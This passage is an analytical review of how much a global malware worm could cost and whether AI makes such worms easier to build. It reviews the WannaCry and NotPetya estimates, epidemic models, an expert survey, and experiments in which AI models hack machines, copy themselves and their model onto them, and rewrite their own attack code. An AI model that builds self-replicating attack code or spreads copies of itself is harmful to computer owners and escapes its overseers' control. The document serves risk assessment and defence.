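The Cambridge researchers used records of malware since 1988 and expert opinion to choose the infection rates for companies. In the mildest version, the worm enters 8 percent of retailers with more than 2,000 employees but only 1 percent of medium-sized mining companies. These rates roughly double in the middle version because the worm can attack a second operating system. They rise by about another third in the most severe version, where the attackers send more emails and employees are easier to fool.

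In CyRiM's scenario, the worm reaches only some of the computers in an infected company. Even in the most vulnerable sectors, such as retail and banking, almost half of the infected companies lose fewer than a fifth of their machines. CyRiM puts the practical upper limit at 40 percent or somewhat more. This conflicts with CyRiM's own description of the worm, which encrypts every computer on a network within minutes. Some infections in 2017 also exceeded the limit. WannaCry infected 90 percent of systems at Telefónica, and NotPetya destroyed 90 percent of one Ukrainian bank's computers. Those were among the worst cases, so a lower average is still possible, but the limit looks too low for a worm that spreads without users clicking on anything.

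To estimate lost sales, the researchers multiplied each company's affected daily revenue by the number of days its systems were down, up to 30. They added the ransoms and $350 per device for cleaning or replacement. For indirect losses, they used a table of worldwide trade between industries to work out how much a stoppage in one would cost the others.

On these assumptions, indirect losses are a little under half of direct ones. The Federal Reserve economists who studied NotPetya estimated its indirect losses at four times the direct loss. That estimate appears to contain a serious mistake, but the gap between the two ratios shows how little anyone knows about indirect losses. At four to one, the mildest Bashe attack would cost almost $300 billion.

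In the most severe version, the worm also erases companies' backups, but CyRiM apparently adds no economic cost for this, only insurance claims for the lost data. The loss per infected company is about $315,000, compared with $317,000 in the middle version, where the backups survive. The whole increase from $159 billion to $193 billion therefore seems to come from infecting more companies. Losing backups should be very expensive, because Maersk and others recovered from NotPetya largely by using theirs. The $193 billion is best read as the cost of a very widespread ransomware worm, and one that really destroyed backups could cost a good deal more.

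CyRiM also leaves out public bodies and companies with fewer than 20 employees, so a repeat of the disruption to English hospitals would add nothing to its total. Only $6 billion of the mildest version's $85 billion falls on Asia, although China had by far the most WannaCry contacts per infected address. However, CyRiM counts lost revenue, which can overstate the harm because lost revenue is larger than lost profit and companies may recover some of it when customers place their delayed orders.

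CyRiM considers even the mildest version unlikely. It places the most severe at the 95th percentile of possible outcomes and says losses could be higher. Lloyd's announcement, *Global ransomware attack could cost businesses almost $200bn, new study finds*, pairs the mildest version's 30 million devices with the most severe version's $193 billion loss.

In 2023 Lloyd's published a far larger figure, $3.5 trillion, for an attack on a major payments system. This figure is not directly comparable with the Bashe estimates. *Lloyd’s systemic risk scenario reveals global economy exposed to $3.5trn* (2023) defines it as the world's lost output over five years, averaged over three levels of severity, whereas the Bashe scenarios count stoppages of at most 30 days. The harm also comes from losing one critical service, not from a worm infecting many computers. Lloyd's acknowledged that nobody had ever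 seen attacks of this kind, according to The Record's *Lloyd’s of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*.

### WannaCry without its kill switch

Halstead and Righetti start from the attacks of 2017 and ask how much worse they could have been. Their simplest calculation takes the 230,000 machines that WannaCry infected in its first seven hours and lets the infections go on doubling every 1.2 hours. After another *t* hours, the number of infected machines is:

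*I(t) = 230,000 × 2^(t/1.2)*

Over the next eight hours the total doubles between six and seven times, growing about a hundredfold to some 24 million machines. After about 13 hours the worm runs out of targets, because only around 400 million computers were running Windows 8 or an older version.

Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage by assuming that the first 230,000 infections cost $2 billion, or about $8,700 each, and that every later infection costs the same. The total reaches $210 billion after eight extra hours and $3.9 trillion after thirteen. The $3.9 trillion total is nearly 5 percent of world output in 2017, and it requires 444 million infections, more than the number of vulnerable computers. They call this model unreliable and consider its results too high.

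The calculation assumes that WannaCry had no kill switch and that nobody had installed the patch, as if the worm had used a zero-day. Microsoft had in fact released the patch 59 days before the attack, so many of the 400 million computers were already safe.

The evidence on removing only the kill switch comes from Kryptos Logic, which thought the worm could plausibly have infected tens of millions of systems or more. Halstead and Righetti combine this with the company's claim to have averted 14 to 16 million infections, and suggest that the total could have been 50 to 200 times higher without the switch. But the 14 to 16 million includes repeat infections. The company estimates that only two to three million separate machines were infected after the switch took effect, or about ten times the 230,000. That is probably too low for a worm with no kill switch, since a newly infected machine that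 reached the domain did not infect others. Tens of millions is possible, but it is an informed guess by people who had watched the traffic.

The doubling time matters even more than the starting number. If infections had doubled every 2.4 hours instead of every 1.2, the worm would have reached only about 2.3 million machines after eight more hours, a tenth as many. If WannaCry had started from a single computer, it must have doubled about every 24 minutes to reach 230,000 in seven hours. At that speed, it would have reached all 400 million machines in a little over four more hours.

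There is no particular reason to think the early rate would have continued. Hutchins bought the domain on a Friday afternoon in Britain, when offices in Europe were about to close for the weekend and those in Asia had already closed. Any computers switched off for the weekend could not have been infected or spread the worm.

### Why growth slows

An outbreak cannot keep doubling when most of the machines it finds are already infected. The *logistic curve* is the simplest model that allows for this:

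*dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)*

Here *I* is the number of infected machines, *N* is the total number the worm could infect, and *β* is the rate at which each infected machine infects others when almost all are still vulnerable. The left side is the speed at which infections increase. When *I* is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential. Once half of the machines are infected, half of those the worm reaches are already infected, so each infected machine produces new infections at half the original rate. Plotted over time, the number of infected machines forms an S-shaped curve that steepens and then flattens.

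A doubling time of 1.2 hours corresponds to a *β* of about 0.58 per hour. The table compares the constant doubling that Halstead and Righetti assume with two logistic curves that start from the same 230,000 machines. In the first curve, all 400 million computers are vulnerable and reachable. In the second, only a tenth are, to illustrate the effect that patches and firewalls might have.

| Extra hours | Constant doubling | Logistic, 400 million machines | Logistic, 40 million machines |
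|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 million | 2 million | 2 million |
| 8 | 24 million | 22 million | 15 million |
| 10 | 78 million | 63 million | 26 million |
| 12 | 248 million | 148 million | 34 million |
| 13 | 444 million | 205 million | 37 million |

The logistic curve makes little difference for the first eight hours. With 400 million reachable machines, it halves the final figure in the table, but the worm still infects 90 percent of those machines within about 17 hours. The curve alone therefore doesn't rule out hundreds of millions of infections. For the total to be much lower, fewer machines would have to be reachable, or people would have to intervene while the worm is spreading.

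Epidemiologists allow for the second possibility by letting infected individuals recover. In the standard version, called SIR for susceptible, infected and recovered, the equation becomes:

*dI/dt = βI(S/N) − μI*

*S* is the number of machines still vulnerable, and *μ* is the rate at which infected machines stop spreading the worm, for instance because somebody unplugs them. When nearly every machine is vulnerable, each infected machine infects *β/μ* others before it stops. Epidemiologists call this ratio the basic reproduction number, and an outbreak can grow only if this number is above 1.

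If WannaCry's *β* was 0.58 and staff had disconnected infected machines after an average of three and a half hours, each machine would have infected two others and the outbreak would have doubled every 2.4 hours. If owners had also patched half of the vulnerable machines, each infection would have led to only one more and the outbreak would have stopped growing.

Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues tested how well such equations describe WannaCry's spread in *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (2022). They used 15 recordings of the worm spreading among 51 virtual machines (simulated computers) on a network cut off from the internet. The recordings differed in how many searches the worm ran at once and how long it waited between them.

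An infected machine often stopped attacking for a while and then resumed. Chernikova and colleagues therefore added a dormant state, in which a machine is infected but temporarily harmless to others. Their model fitted 14 of the 15 recordings better than SIR and two other standard models, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. The dormant state delays infections but does not change the basic reproduction number, which is still *β/μ*, because a machine that wakes up goes on to infect the same number of others.

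This is good evidence that WannaCry spread in bursts, but weak evidence about the size of a global outbreak. Each recording contains only five to ten infected machines, and Chernikova and colleagues warn that different parameter values can fit the same curve. They inferred recovery from machines that stopped attacking long before the recording ended, and did not observe how quickly a company reacts. Halstead and Righetti cite the study as support for exponential growth before the kill switch, but 51 machines on one closed network cannot show how fast infections doubled on the internet.

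WannaCry infected only about a fifth of the machines it contacted, although all of them were supposed to be running a vulnerable version of Windows. Chernikova and colleagues suggest that some were immune. EternalBlue's tendency to fail on the first few attempts may also have contributed. A count of vulnerable computers, like the 400 million, is therefore an upper limit on how many a worm can infect, and the actual number would probably be far lower.

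The basic equations also assume that every machine can contact every other, which is reasonable in one office but not across the internet. Chernikova and colleagues extended their model to networks in which each machine can reach only certain others. In this model, an outbreak dies out if *λβ/μ* is no greater than 1, where *β* is now the chance of infection over a single connection and *λ* is larger for more densely connected networks. In their simulations, the worm infected a smaller share of machines in networks with few connections and long paths between machines. Firewalls between or within companies make networks more like this.

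### Whether defenders would have time

Halstead and Righetti think defenders' responses make damage above $200 billion less plausible. The longer an outbreak lasts, the more organisations hear about it and can patch or disconnect their computers. Dozens of English hospital trusts did so within hours of WannaCry's arrival. Such responses help much less against spread inside a single company. Maersk needed about two hours to disconnect a network that NotPetya had crossed in seven minutes.

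Attackers could also give defenders less warning by delaying the payload until the worm had reached many machines. Halstead and Righetti note that this has precedents. Stuxnet's payload stayed inactive until it found the control systems of the Iranian plant, and EternalRocks waited before contacting its creator's server. The delay would make the worm harder to write, and the traffic from its searches for machines to infect could still reveal it.

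WannaCry provides some evidence that the delay could work. After the kill switch took effect, the worm infected at least 15,000 machines at one organisation without encrypting any files, and the managers may never have known. A worm that spread this quietly and encrypted everything a week later would leave defenders almost no time to react. Better detection software might detect such a worm today, but the SIR model's steady rate of recovery is too optimistic if the attacker delays encryption.

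### Why costs may not follow infections

The $210 billion and $3.9 trillion figures also depend on every infection costing the same, which Halstead and Righetti doubt for two reasons. A company may have to stop work once 10 percent of its computers are infected, so infecting the other 90 percent would add much less to the loss. And cleaning 100 million machines may cost less than 100 times as much as cleaning one million, because technicians can reuse a method that works. Halstead and Righetti guess that these effects make damage above $100 billion less plausible.

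CyRiM's figures also suggest a lower estimate. The mildest Bashe attack costs about $2,800 per infected machine, a third of the $8,700 in the WannaCry calculation. At $2,800, the 24 million infections after eight extra hours would cost $67 billion instead of $210 billion. The CrowdStrike outage cost only $200 to $640 per machine, but a worm that destroys data would cost more.

Halstead and Righetti do not discuss the opposing argument that, beyond some number of infections, each further one could cost more than the last. After NotPetya, customers with several alternative suppliers had no measurable loss, but in a global outbreak those suppliers might be down too. Technicians and new computers would also be scarce, as they are in CyRiM's scenario, so repairs would take longer. Nobody knows how many infections it would take for the cost of each further one to start rising, because no attack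 has come close to that number.

### From trillions to $100 billion

Halstead and Righetti make two more calculations, both for a version of NotPetya that spreads worldwide by searching the internet for victims, as WannaCry did.

The first calculation applies the Ukrainian finance minister's estimate, a loss of 0.5 percent of GDP, to world output of $81.7 trillion, which gives $408 billion. This result has all the weaknesses of the minister's estimate, which came within days of the attack. The calculation also assumes that every country would have suffered as badly as Ukraine, where most businesses had the attackers' backdoor.

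The other estimate uses an official's claim that NotPetya destroyed 5 percent of Ukraine's computers beyond recovery. Halstead and Righetti apply that share to the world's two billion computers, which gives 100 million, and assume each would cost $500 to replace. They give the total as $25 billion, but 100 million computers at $500 each comes to $50 billion. Both figures cover only replacement computers and leave out lost business, which is the largest part of the loss in the Bashe scenarios.

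These results range from $25 billion to almost $4 trillion. Halstead and Righetti settle on about $100 billion for a worst-case version of WannaCry or NotPetya in 2017, a figure they reach by judgment rather than calculation. They discount the higher results because defenders would respond and the cost per machine would fall, and they take the Bashe scenarios as a sign that damage could approach $100 billion but not go much higher.

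Only the mildest Bashe scenario supports that reading, since the others cost $159 billion and $193 billion. Halstead and Righetti call the mildest the most similar to a worst-case WannaCry, but they say it is unclear which scenario best represents one. WannaCry could attack roughly 20 percent of the world's computers, while the mildest scenario's worm can attack 43 percent. Scaling that scenario's $85 billion cost down in proportion would give about $40 billion, but a worm that needs no clicks could also enter far more than 1 to 9 percent of companies. The first difference lowers the estimate and the second raises it, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger. About $100 billion is a reasonable order of magnitude for 2017, though the true figure could easily be a third of that or twice as much.

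For a worm released today, they use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion. The lower end is about what they think NotPetya cost, and the upper end is close to the middle Bashe scenario. The upper end is above their $100 billion figure for 2017 because it is meant as a rough ceiling, while the 2017 figure is closer to a best guess. It is higher even though they argue that such worms have become harder to spread. Microsoft knew of no Windows 10 computer that WannaCry had infected, and newer security software can detect when one machine suddenly contacts thousands of others.

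The range is their own judgement, as they did not survey experts directly on how much damage a single attack could do. They add that without details of how a new worm would be built, it is hard to know how well current defences would work, and that the most knowledgeable people work with classified information. The whole range is far above the $1 billion threshold in California law but below OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars.

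## Whether AI makes such worms easier to build

The $10 billion to $150 billion range applies only if somebody builds and releases a worm. Halstead and Righetti count only two major worms from 2009 to 2025, WannaCry and NotPetya, and both used leaked exploits that the NSA had written. Two studies from 2026 examine whether AI could remove the need for such a leak. The GovAI study estimates how much the risk would rise if AI could help ordinary hackers write elite exploits. A team at the University of Toronto built a worm that needs no elite exploit, because an AI model chooses an attack for each machine.

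### Why elite exploits are scarce

The 2017 leak is one reason to treat the exploit as the main bottleneck, and prices are another. Brokers who resell exploits to governments pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite one, according to Halstead and Righetti. The highest price that one broker offers has risen from $3 million in 2019 to $7 million. If many individual professional hackers could write such exploits, the supply would be large and the price would collapse.

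An exploit's price differs from its development cost. Halstead and Righetti assume that EternalBlue took one to five person-years of work and estimate that it cost the NSA between $182,000 and $910,000. They put a lone professional hacker's budget at $10,000 or less per operation, and conclude that such hackers almost certainly cannot develop elite exploits. This argument is weaker than it looks, because nearly all of the estimated cost is salaries, which a hacker working alone does not pay. The skill and time required are more convincing obstacles, and both have grown since 2017. EternalBlue gave full control of a machine by itself, whereas an attacker today would probably have to combine three or four exploits to get the same result.

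Halstead and Righetti also used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, to search Google's public list of zero-day exploits that attackers had used. It found about four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024 and about five in 2025. Their developers were the United States and its allies, companies that sell spyware to governments, and one prize-winning security researcher. Nobody outside GovAI has checked this analysis, and the list leaves out undetected exploits. But if lone criminals had been using elite exploits, some of their attacks would probably have become public.

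### How the risk model works

The GovAI model sorts attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class it multiplies two probabilities: that a randomly chosen attacker could build a data-damaging worm within a year, and that at least one attacker in the class would release such a worm if able to. If *pᵢ* is the result for class *i*, the chance of at least one attack in a year is:

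*P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)*

Each bracket is the chance that one class does not attack, so multiplying them gives the chance that none does. The expected damage for the year is *P* times the damage from one worm. For example, a 20 percent chance of a $10 billion worm gives $2 billion in expected damage. The model covers only the first worm, because that worm might lead to better security or encourage imitators, and either would change the risk of a second.

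Halstead and Righetti chose the damage figures themselves. For the probabilities, they gave their own estimates and surveyed cybersecurity experts and *superforecasters*, people who have scored highly in forecasting tournaments. The table shows the median answers in percent, in the order authors, experts, superforecasters.

| Attacker | Estimated number | Could write an elite exploit | Could do the rest of the work | At least one would be willing |
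|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 1 million | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 1 | 99 / 90 / 99 |
| Lone professional | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.1 / 0 / 0.5 | 8 / 0 / 7 | 85 / 85 / 99 |
| Team of ten, such as a criminal group | 100 to 1,000 | 6 / 1 / 25 | 33 / 5 / 50 | 4 / 60 / 90 |
| State such as North Korea or Iran | 10 to 50 | 33 / 27 / 70 | 100 / 55 / 95 | 4 / 57 / 18 |
| State such as the US, China or Russia | About 5 | 95 / 94 / 95 | 100 / 98 / 99 | 3 / 35 / 5 |

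All three groups think the people most willing to release a worm are the least able to build one. They disagree much more about the organised attackers in the middle. Halstead and Righetti put the chance that any criminal or terrorist group would be willing to release one at 4 percent, because no such group has released a worm that it expected to cause destruction on a national or global scale. The median superforecaster put it at 90 percent.

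With Halstead and Righetti's own figures, the formula gives a chance of about 4 percent a year, nearly all of it from states. With the experts' medians it gives 38 percent, and with the superforecasters' medians 26 percent. These results are rough because median answers to separate questions may not be consistent with each other. Halstead and Righetti write that the three groups generally agree on the order of magnitude of the risk, which is compatible with the ninefold gap between the lowest and highest results.

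The history of such worms is more consistent with the lower figures. Two worms in the 17 years from 2009 to 2025 is about 12 percent a year. Both used exploits from the same leak, so it may be fairer to count them as one event, which gives 6 percent. If the experts' 38 percent were right, the chance of no worm in the eight years after 2017 would have been only about 2 percent. The experts seem to have overestimated how willing states are to release such worms. They gave a 35 percent chance each year that at least one of the strongest cyber powers would release a data-damaging worm if it could, but the only known case is NotPetya.

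The survey was also very small. Halstead and Righetti invited 33 people and paid them an average of about $700. In the summer of 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight experts replied. When the survey was repeated that winter, 13 superforecasters replied but only four experts did, and the expert figures in the table come from those four. Halstead and Righetti had recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had already commented on drafts of the study.

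### If AI could write the exploits

To estimate what AI might add, Halstead and Righetti asked respondents to imagine that a study at the end of 2025 finds the most advanced AI models let a quarter of lone professional hackers develop elite exploits within three months of full-time work. In the default scenario, the models are also *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download and run them, and they have no safeguards against misuse.

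Halstead and Righetti estimate that in this scenario, expected damage from the first worm rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, with wide confidence intervals. Much of that increase depends on whether AI also helps with the rest of the worm. They give a lone professional who already has an elite exploit only an 8 percent chance of completing the other steps. If AI raised these hackers' chance of writing the exploit from 0.1 to 25 percent and nothing else changed, the yearly chance of an attack would rise by less than two percentage points. If AI also did everything else for them, it would rise by about 20 points. Halstead and Righetti think an AI model that is good at writing exploits would probably be good at the other steps too, since both depend on general coding ability.

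The formula may understate the danger from individuals because it treats everyone in a class as equally capable. A figure of 25 percent effectively means a one-in-four chance that all lone professionals can write elite exploits, and otherwise none can. But in the scenario, a quarter of them definitely can, which would be 2,500 to 25,000 people. If 8 percent of those could also do the rest of the work, 200 to 2,000 people could build a worm, and it would take only one of them to release it. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that it might have been better to include the number of attackers separately in the model.

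However, the calculation assumes that AI does not help defenders. A software maker could use the same model to find and fix the flaw first.

Respondents also estimated the overall risk without using the model. In the AI scenario, their median probability of at least one worm costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of the year's total damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. If the historical rate of such worms is one in 17 years, counting only NotPetya, tripling it would mean one about every six years.

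The dollar figures are much further from the historical record. On the GovAI estimates, WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $11 billion, or $650 million a year when spread over the 17 years. Even if "tens of billions" meant only $10 billion, a fivefold increase to that level would imply that respondents expected $2 billion a year without better AI, about three times the historical average. They may have been right to allow for a worm far worse than NotPetya, but their estimates then rest mainly on judgement about an event that has never happened. Nobody will be able to score those estimates, because they concern a hypothetical study.

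The tripling is more useful than the dollar totals because a respondent who is too pessimistic in both scenarios can still be right about the ratio between them. It is reasonable evidence that informed people expect AI-written exploits to raise the risk substantially, but 21 respondents are too few to establish by how much.

### Claude Mythos and the forecasts

The median expert expected AI to reach the level in the scenario in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. When they made these forecasts, leading models were good at finding vulnerabilities but weak at turning them into exploits. That changed in 2026 with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. Halstead and Righetti write that exploit development "improved dramatically" and that both forecasts now look conservative.

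They do not think AI has reached the level in their scenario, because no version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards was publicly available when they wrote. They also had not studied its exploit-writing in depth. They say only that it is difficult to rule out that an unprotected, open-weight model as capable as Mythos would meet the definition. Finding out would require giving such a model to a group of professional hackers and counting how many succeeded.

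The estimate of $1 billion to $10 billion a year therefore describes what might follow if anyone could run a model similar to Mythos without restrictions, not the present risk from Mythos. The median respondents in both groups thought that safeguards would reduce the risk, mainly by stopping less skilled attackers, since skilled ones could probably get around them. They also thought that giving trusted defenders the model four months before everyone else would help. Several respondents doubted that four months would be enough, and some pointed out that releasing an open-weight version afterwards would undo much of the benefit.

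How long restrictions help depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could break into a vulnerable computer and install a working copy of an AI model on it. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in 33 percent of attempts, the same rate as OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Two leading models of the previous generation, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, succeeded in 0 and 6 percent. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 81 percent.

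On this task, a small open-weight model outperformed the previous generation of leading models but was still well behind the best current one. This suggests that restricting the strongest models delays the spread of their capabilities for a limited time. The result does not show that open-weight models are close to writing elite exploits, because the targets were web applications with known types of weakness, which are much easier to attack than a fully updated version of Windows.

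### The Toronto worm

Halstead and Righetti deliberately left out worms that can change how they attack after release. Some of their reviewers had suggested that such worms might do comparable damage without an elite exploit. A team supervised by Nicolas Papernot at the University of Toronto has since built one as an experiment, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026).

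WannaCry tried the same exploit on every machine and failed on patched ones. The Toronto worm examines each machine, uses an AI model to identify possible flaws, and tries an attack. If the attack fails, the worm feeds the result back to the model to generate a different one. Once it has full control of a machine, it copies itself there, and the copy looks for further targets. Fixing one flaw would stop only one kind of attack.

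The worm ran on an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one A100, a chip that many data centres use for AI. When the worm takes over a computer with such a chip, it can install a copy of the model there. Copies of the worm on other computers send their prompts to one of these machines. An AI company therefore could not stop the worm by closing an account, and the attacker would not have to pay for the computing.

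Guan and colleagues tested the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and connected devices. Each machine had at least one weakness that real attackers commonly exploit. Some were known software flaws, including the one that EternalBlue exploits, and others were mistakes such as default passwords and careless settings. The researchers released the worm from one computer, left it alone for seven days and repeated the experiment 15 times.

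| Result | Average per run |
|---|---|
| Weaknesses correctly identified | 31.3 |
| Machines under the worm's full control | 23.1 |
| Machines running a new copy of the worm | 20.4 |

The worm took full control of 70 percent of the machines and copied itself to 62 percent. Guan and colleagues report the first figure as 73.8 percent of the network, but they seem to have divided by the 31.3 weaknesses identified instead of the 33 machines.

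Individual attacks were much less reliable, with only 44 percent of attempts giving the worm full control. In two-thirds of the failures, the model had chosen a suitable attack but written faulty code for it. The worm still took over most of the network because other copies retried the machines where earlier attacks had failed, and the model did not make the same mistakes every time.

The researchers also tested the worm on three more machines, with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training. They gave the worm access to published information about these flaws, and it took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Guan and colleagues conclude that such a worm could exploit new flaws within days, before most organisations had installed a patch. But for two of the three flaws, the published information included instructions for exploiting them. Those two flaws also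 only let an intruder who is already on a machine gain more control of it. The test shows that the worm can quickly adopt a published attack, which is easier than working out a new one from a brief warning.

### Reasons for doubt

The test network was much easier to attack than a real one. Every machine had a weakness, none ran antivirus software or an active firewall, and each could reach all the others. Guan and colleagues say they were testing how well the worm could reason about individual weaknesses, not whether it could find a few vulnerable machines among many secure ones or escape detection. On a monitored network, the worm's many failed attacks might have alerted somebody on the first day. Guan and colleagues left out concealment on purpose and, as they point out, a criminal could add it, but nobody knows how well it would work or how much harder it would make the worm to build.

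The worm was also slow. It took about five days to reach half of the network because it had to query the AI model hundreds of times for each target. The number of infected machines in Toronto at first rose by a roughly constant three a day, whereas WannaCry's infections doubled in a little over an hour and accelerated as each new copy infected more machines. The small network may partly explain this slow growth, and faster chips and models will speed up such worms. At close to this speed, though, defenders would have days to respond, compared with the minutes Maersk had.

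The worm's computing needs could limit it further. Five of the 33 test machines represented computers with a suitable chip. Manufacturers have shipped millions of such chips, but the world has about two billion computers, and many offices have no such chip. In those offices, the worm would depend on a connection to a machine elsewhere, and a firewall might block that connection.

The main experiment did not fully test this part of the design, because all the copies used a shared pool of chips that the researchers provided. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this pool may have made the worm spread faster than it would have from a single chip. In a separate test with real chips attached, the worm installed a working copy of itself and its model in 69 percent of 32 attempts.

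It is also unclear how much the AI reduced the skill needed to build the worm. The model kept making errors when it tried to install copies, so the researchers wrote tools that handled most of that work. They also designed the system that divides an attack into stages, records what has failed and gives the model relevant technical information. In earlier evaluations, small models had been too weak for serious hacking, and Guan and colleagues attribute their better results to this system. If they are right, specialists did much of the difficult work, and a hobbyist could not get a worm just by asking the same open-weight model for one.

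That protection would disappear if somebody published a similar system, as the Shadow Brokers did with EternalBlue. Guan and colleagues withheld important details and restricted access to the code for this reason. They also confined the worm to the test network with controls that it could not reach. This precaution proved sensible because the worm sometimes rewrote its own code when an attack failed.

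The prototype is good evidence that a worm can spread without relying on one powerful exploit, but weak evidence that such a worm could now cause another NotPetya. A slow worm might still do great damage if it stayed hidden and then destroyed data on every infected machine at once, but the researchers did not try to build one.

### From patches to exploits

Criminals are already using AI for parts of this work. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day exploit held by an attacker that the company believes was developed with AI's help. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the exploit first.

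In November 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that the company's researchers had found an AI program called exploit_agent on an exposed server. The program examined software updates to see which flaws they fixed, wrote attacks on those flaws and could try them on computers whose owners had not yet updated, without a hacker directing each step. Matthews (2026) summarises the report in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*.

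The server also held data stolen from victims, so its operator had probably broken into some organisations. Google did not disclose how many the program had successfully attacked. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. An exploit for a website falls far short of one that works on hundreds of millions of Windows computers, and Matthews does not describe the program as a worm. Google also has a commercial interest in the subject, since its announcement, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), promotes the company's AI security product.

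Still, working backwards from patches to exploits could ease the elite-exploit bottleneck. In 2017 Microsoft released its patch for the Windows file-sharing flaw a month before EternalBlue leaked. Anyone who could have turned that patch into a reliable exploit would not have needed the leak. If AI becomes able to do this for flaws as serious as that one, attackers could get an elite exploit whenever a software maker fixes a suitable flaw. The exploit would work only on machines without the update, but in 2017 there were enough of these for both worms to spread.

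AI can also help defenders by finding flaws before attackers do. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes from published statistics that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. But each patch also gives attackers a clue to the flaw it fixes. If AI finds flaws faster than organisations can install the fixes, more machines could be open to known attacks for a while, even as the newest software becomes safer. The English hospital trusts infected by WannaCry had not installed one critical update on all their machines 59 days after its release.

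Halstead and Righetti think the overall effect on attackers and defenders is uncertain and likely to change over time. The effect depends heavily on the kind of worm. If a worm needs an elite exploit, Microsoft can protect most Windows users with a single update, provided it learns of the flaw early enough. The Toronto worm also used default passwords and careless settings, which each organisation has to find and correct for itself. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told Matthews that attackers are still mostly exploiting known, unfixed problems, but much faster and on a larger scale.

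## What limited the damage

AI may let more people build worms, but the limits that held back earlier worms could still apply to new ones. No case has clearly cost more than about $10 billion, a tenth of the worst-case estimate for 2017. Most of the worm counts in the table come from Halstead and Righetti, and the BadRabbit figure comes from Maschmeyer. The costs are rough ranges.

| Case | How it spread | Machines | Payload | Cost | What ended it |
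|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | Email attachments that people opened | Up to 50 million | Corrupted documents | Hundreds of millions of dollars to $8.75 billion | Probably warnings to users |
| Slammer, 2003 | By itself, through database software | At least 75,000 | None, but its traffic clogged networks | No reliable figure | It ran out of vulnerable machines |
| Conficker, 2008 | By itself, through Windows | 3.5 million to 10 million | A botnet, barely used | No reliable figure | Its operators held back |
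| WannaCry, 2017 | By itself, through Windows file sharing | 230,000 in seven hours | Encrypted files | $1 billion to $4 billion | A researcher triggered the kill switch |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Tax software, then stolen passwords and Windows flaws | About 664,000 | Destroyed data | $3 billion to $10 billion | The attackers closed the delivery route; companies disconnected |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | A fake update that people accepted | About 200 targets | Reversible encryption | Very small | Each new victim had to accept the update |
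| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A supplier's faulty update | 8.5 million | Crashes, with data intact | $1.7 billion to $5.4 billion | The supplier withdrew the update |

Luck limited part of the damage. WannaCry contained a kill switch that a researcher found within hours, and a power cut in Ghana saved the server Maersk needed to recover from NotPetya. It also helped that WannaCry struck on a Friday. The National Audit Office found that it caused little disruption to English family doctors, who mostly close at weekends. Over the next four months, health officials identified 21 more hospital trusts whose computers had contacted the kill-switch domain but had not locked anyone out. Some of these contacts may have come from security staff investigating the worm. If all 21 trusts were infected, 55 trusts could have had locked computers without the kill switch, instead of 34.

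Nobody can count on the next attacker making the same mistakes. Five other limits were less accidental.

### Patches and newer versions of Windows

Microsoft released its fix 59 days before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya, which was not long by the standards of the time. Research on 2008 to 2014, cited by Halstead and Righetti, suggests that a typical patch took about 100 days to reach half of users. Depending on the program, it took 15 to 268 days to reach half of users and 129 to 799 days to reach 90 percent.

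People now seem to install patches much faster. Microsoft reported in 2021 that 80 to 90 percent of Windows patches were installed within a month. When attackers were exploiting flaws in its Exchange email software that year, owners patched 80 percent of servers within 10 days and more than 92 percent within 23 days. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that patches for widely used software now reach 90 percent of machines within two weeks to three months. They found no good recent data beyond Microsoft's own figures, and the Exchange patching was probably faster than usual because the danger was well known.

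Faster patching slows a worm's spread as well as reducing the number of computers it can infect. Suppose half of the vulnerable computers lacked the patch when WannaCry was doubling every 1.2 hours. If only a tenth had lacked it, the worm's random scans would have found victims a fifth as often, and the outbreak would have doubled roughly every six hours. Over eight hours, it would have grown about two and a half times instead of a hundredfold.

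But the machines that stay unpatched are often important ones, such as hospital scanners and factory equipment. *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (Healey, 2022) reports that Chinese intelligence teams broke into more than 30,000 Exchange servers despite the quick response. Johansmeyer cites the political scientist Max Smeets, who calls cyber weapons "short-lived", unlike Kalashnikov rifles from the 1950s that can still kill. An exploit does lose value quickly once a patch exists, but WannaCry still stopped TSMC's factories almost seventeen months after the patch.

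A worm that used a zero-day would avoid this limit completely, since it could do most of its damage before a patch existed.

Windows 10 might offer some protection even against an unknown flaw, because it made exploits harder to run, protected the core of the operating system better and used machine learning to recognise malicious behaviour. Microsoft knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry and claimed that the system "either fully prevented or mitigated" NotPetya. Windows 10 S, a locked-down edition, reportedly blocked NotPetya by default.

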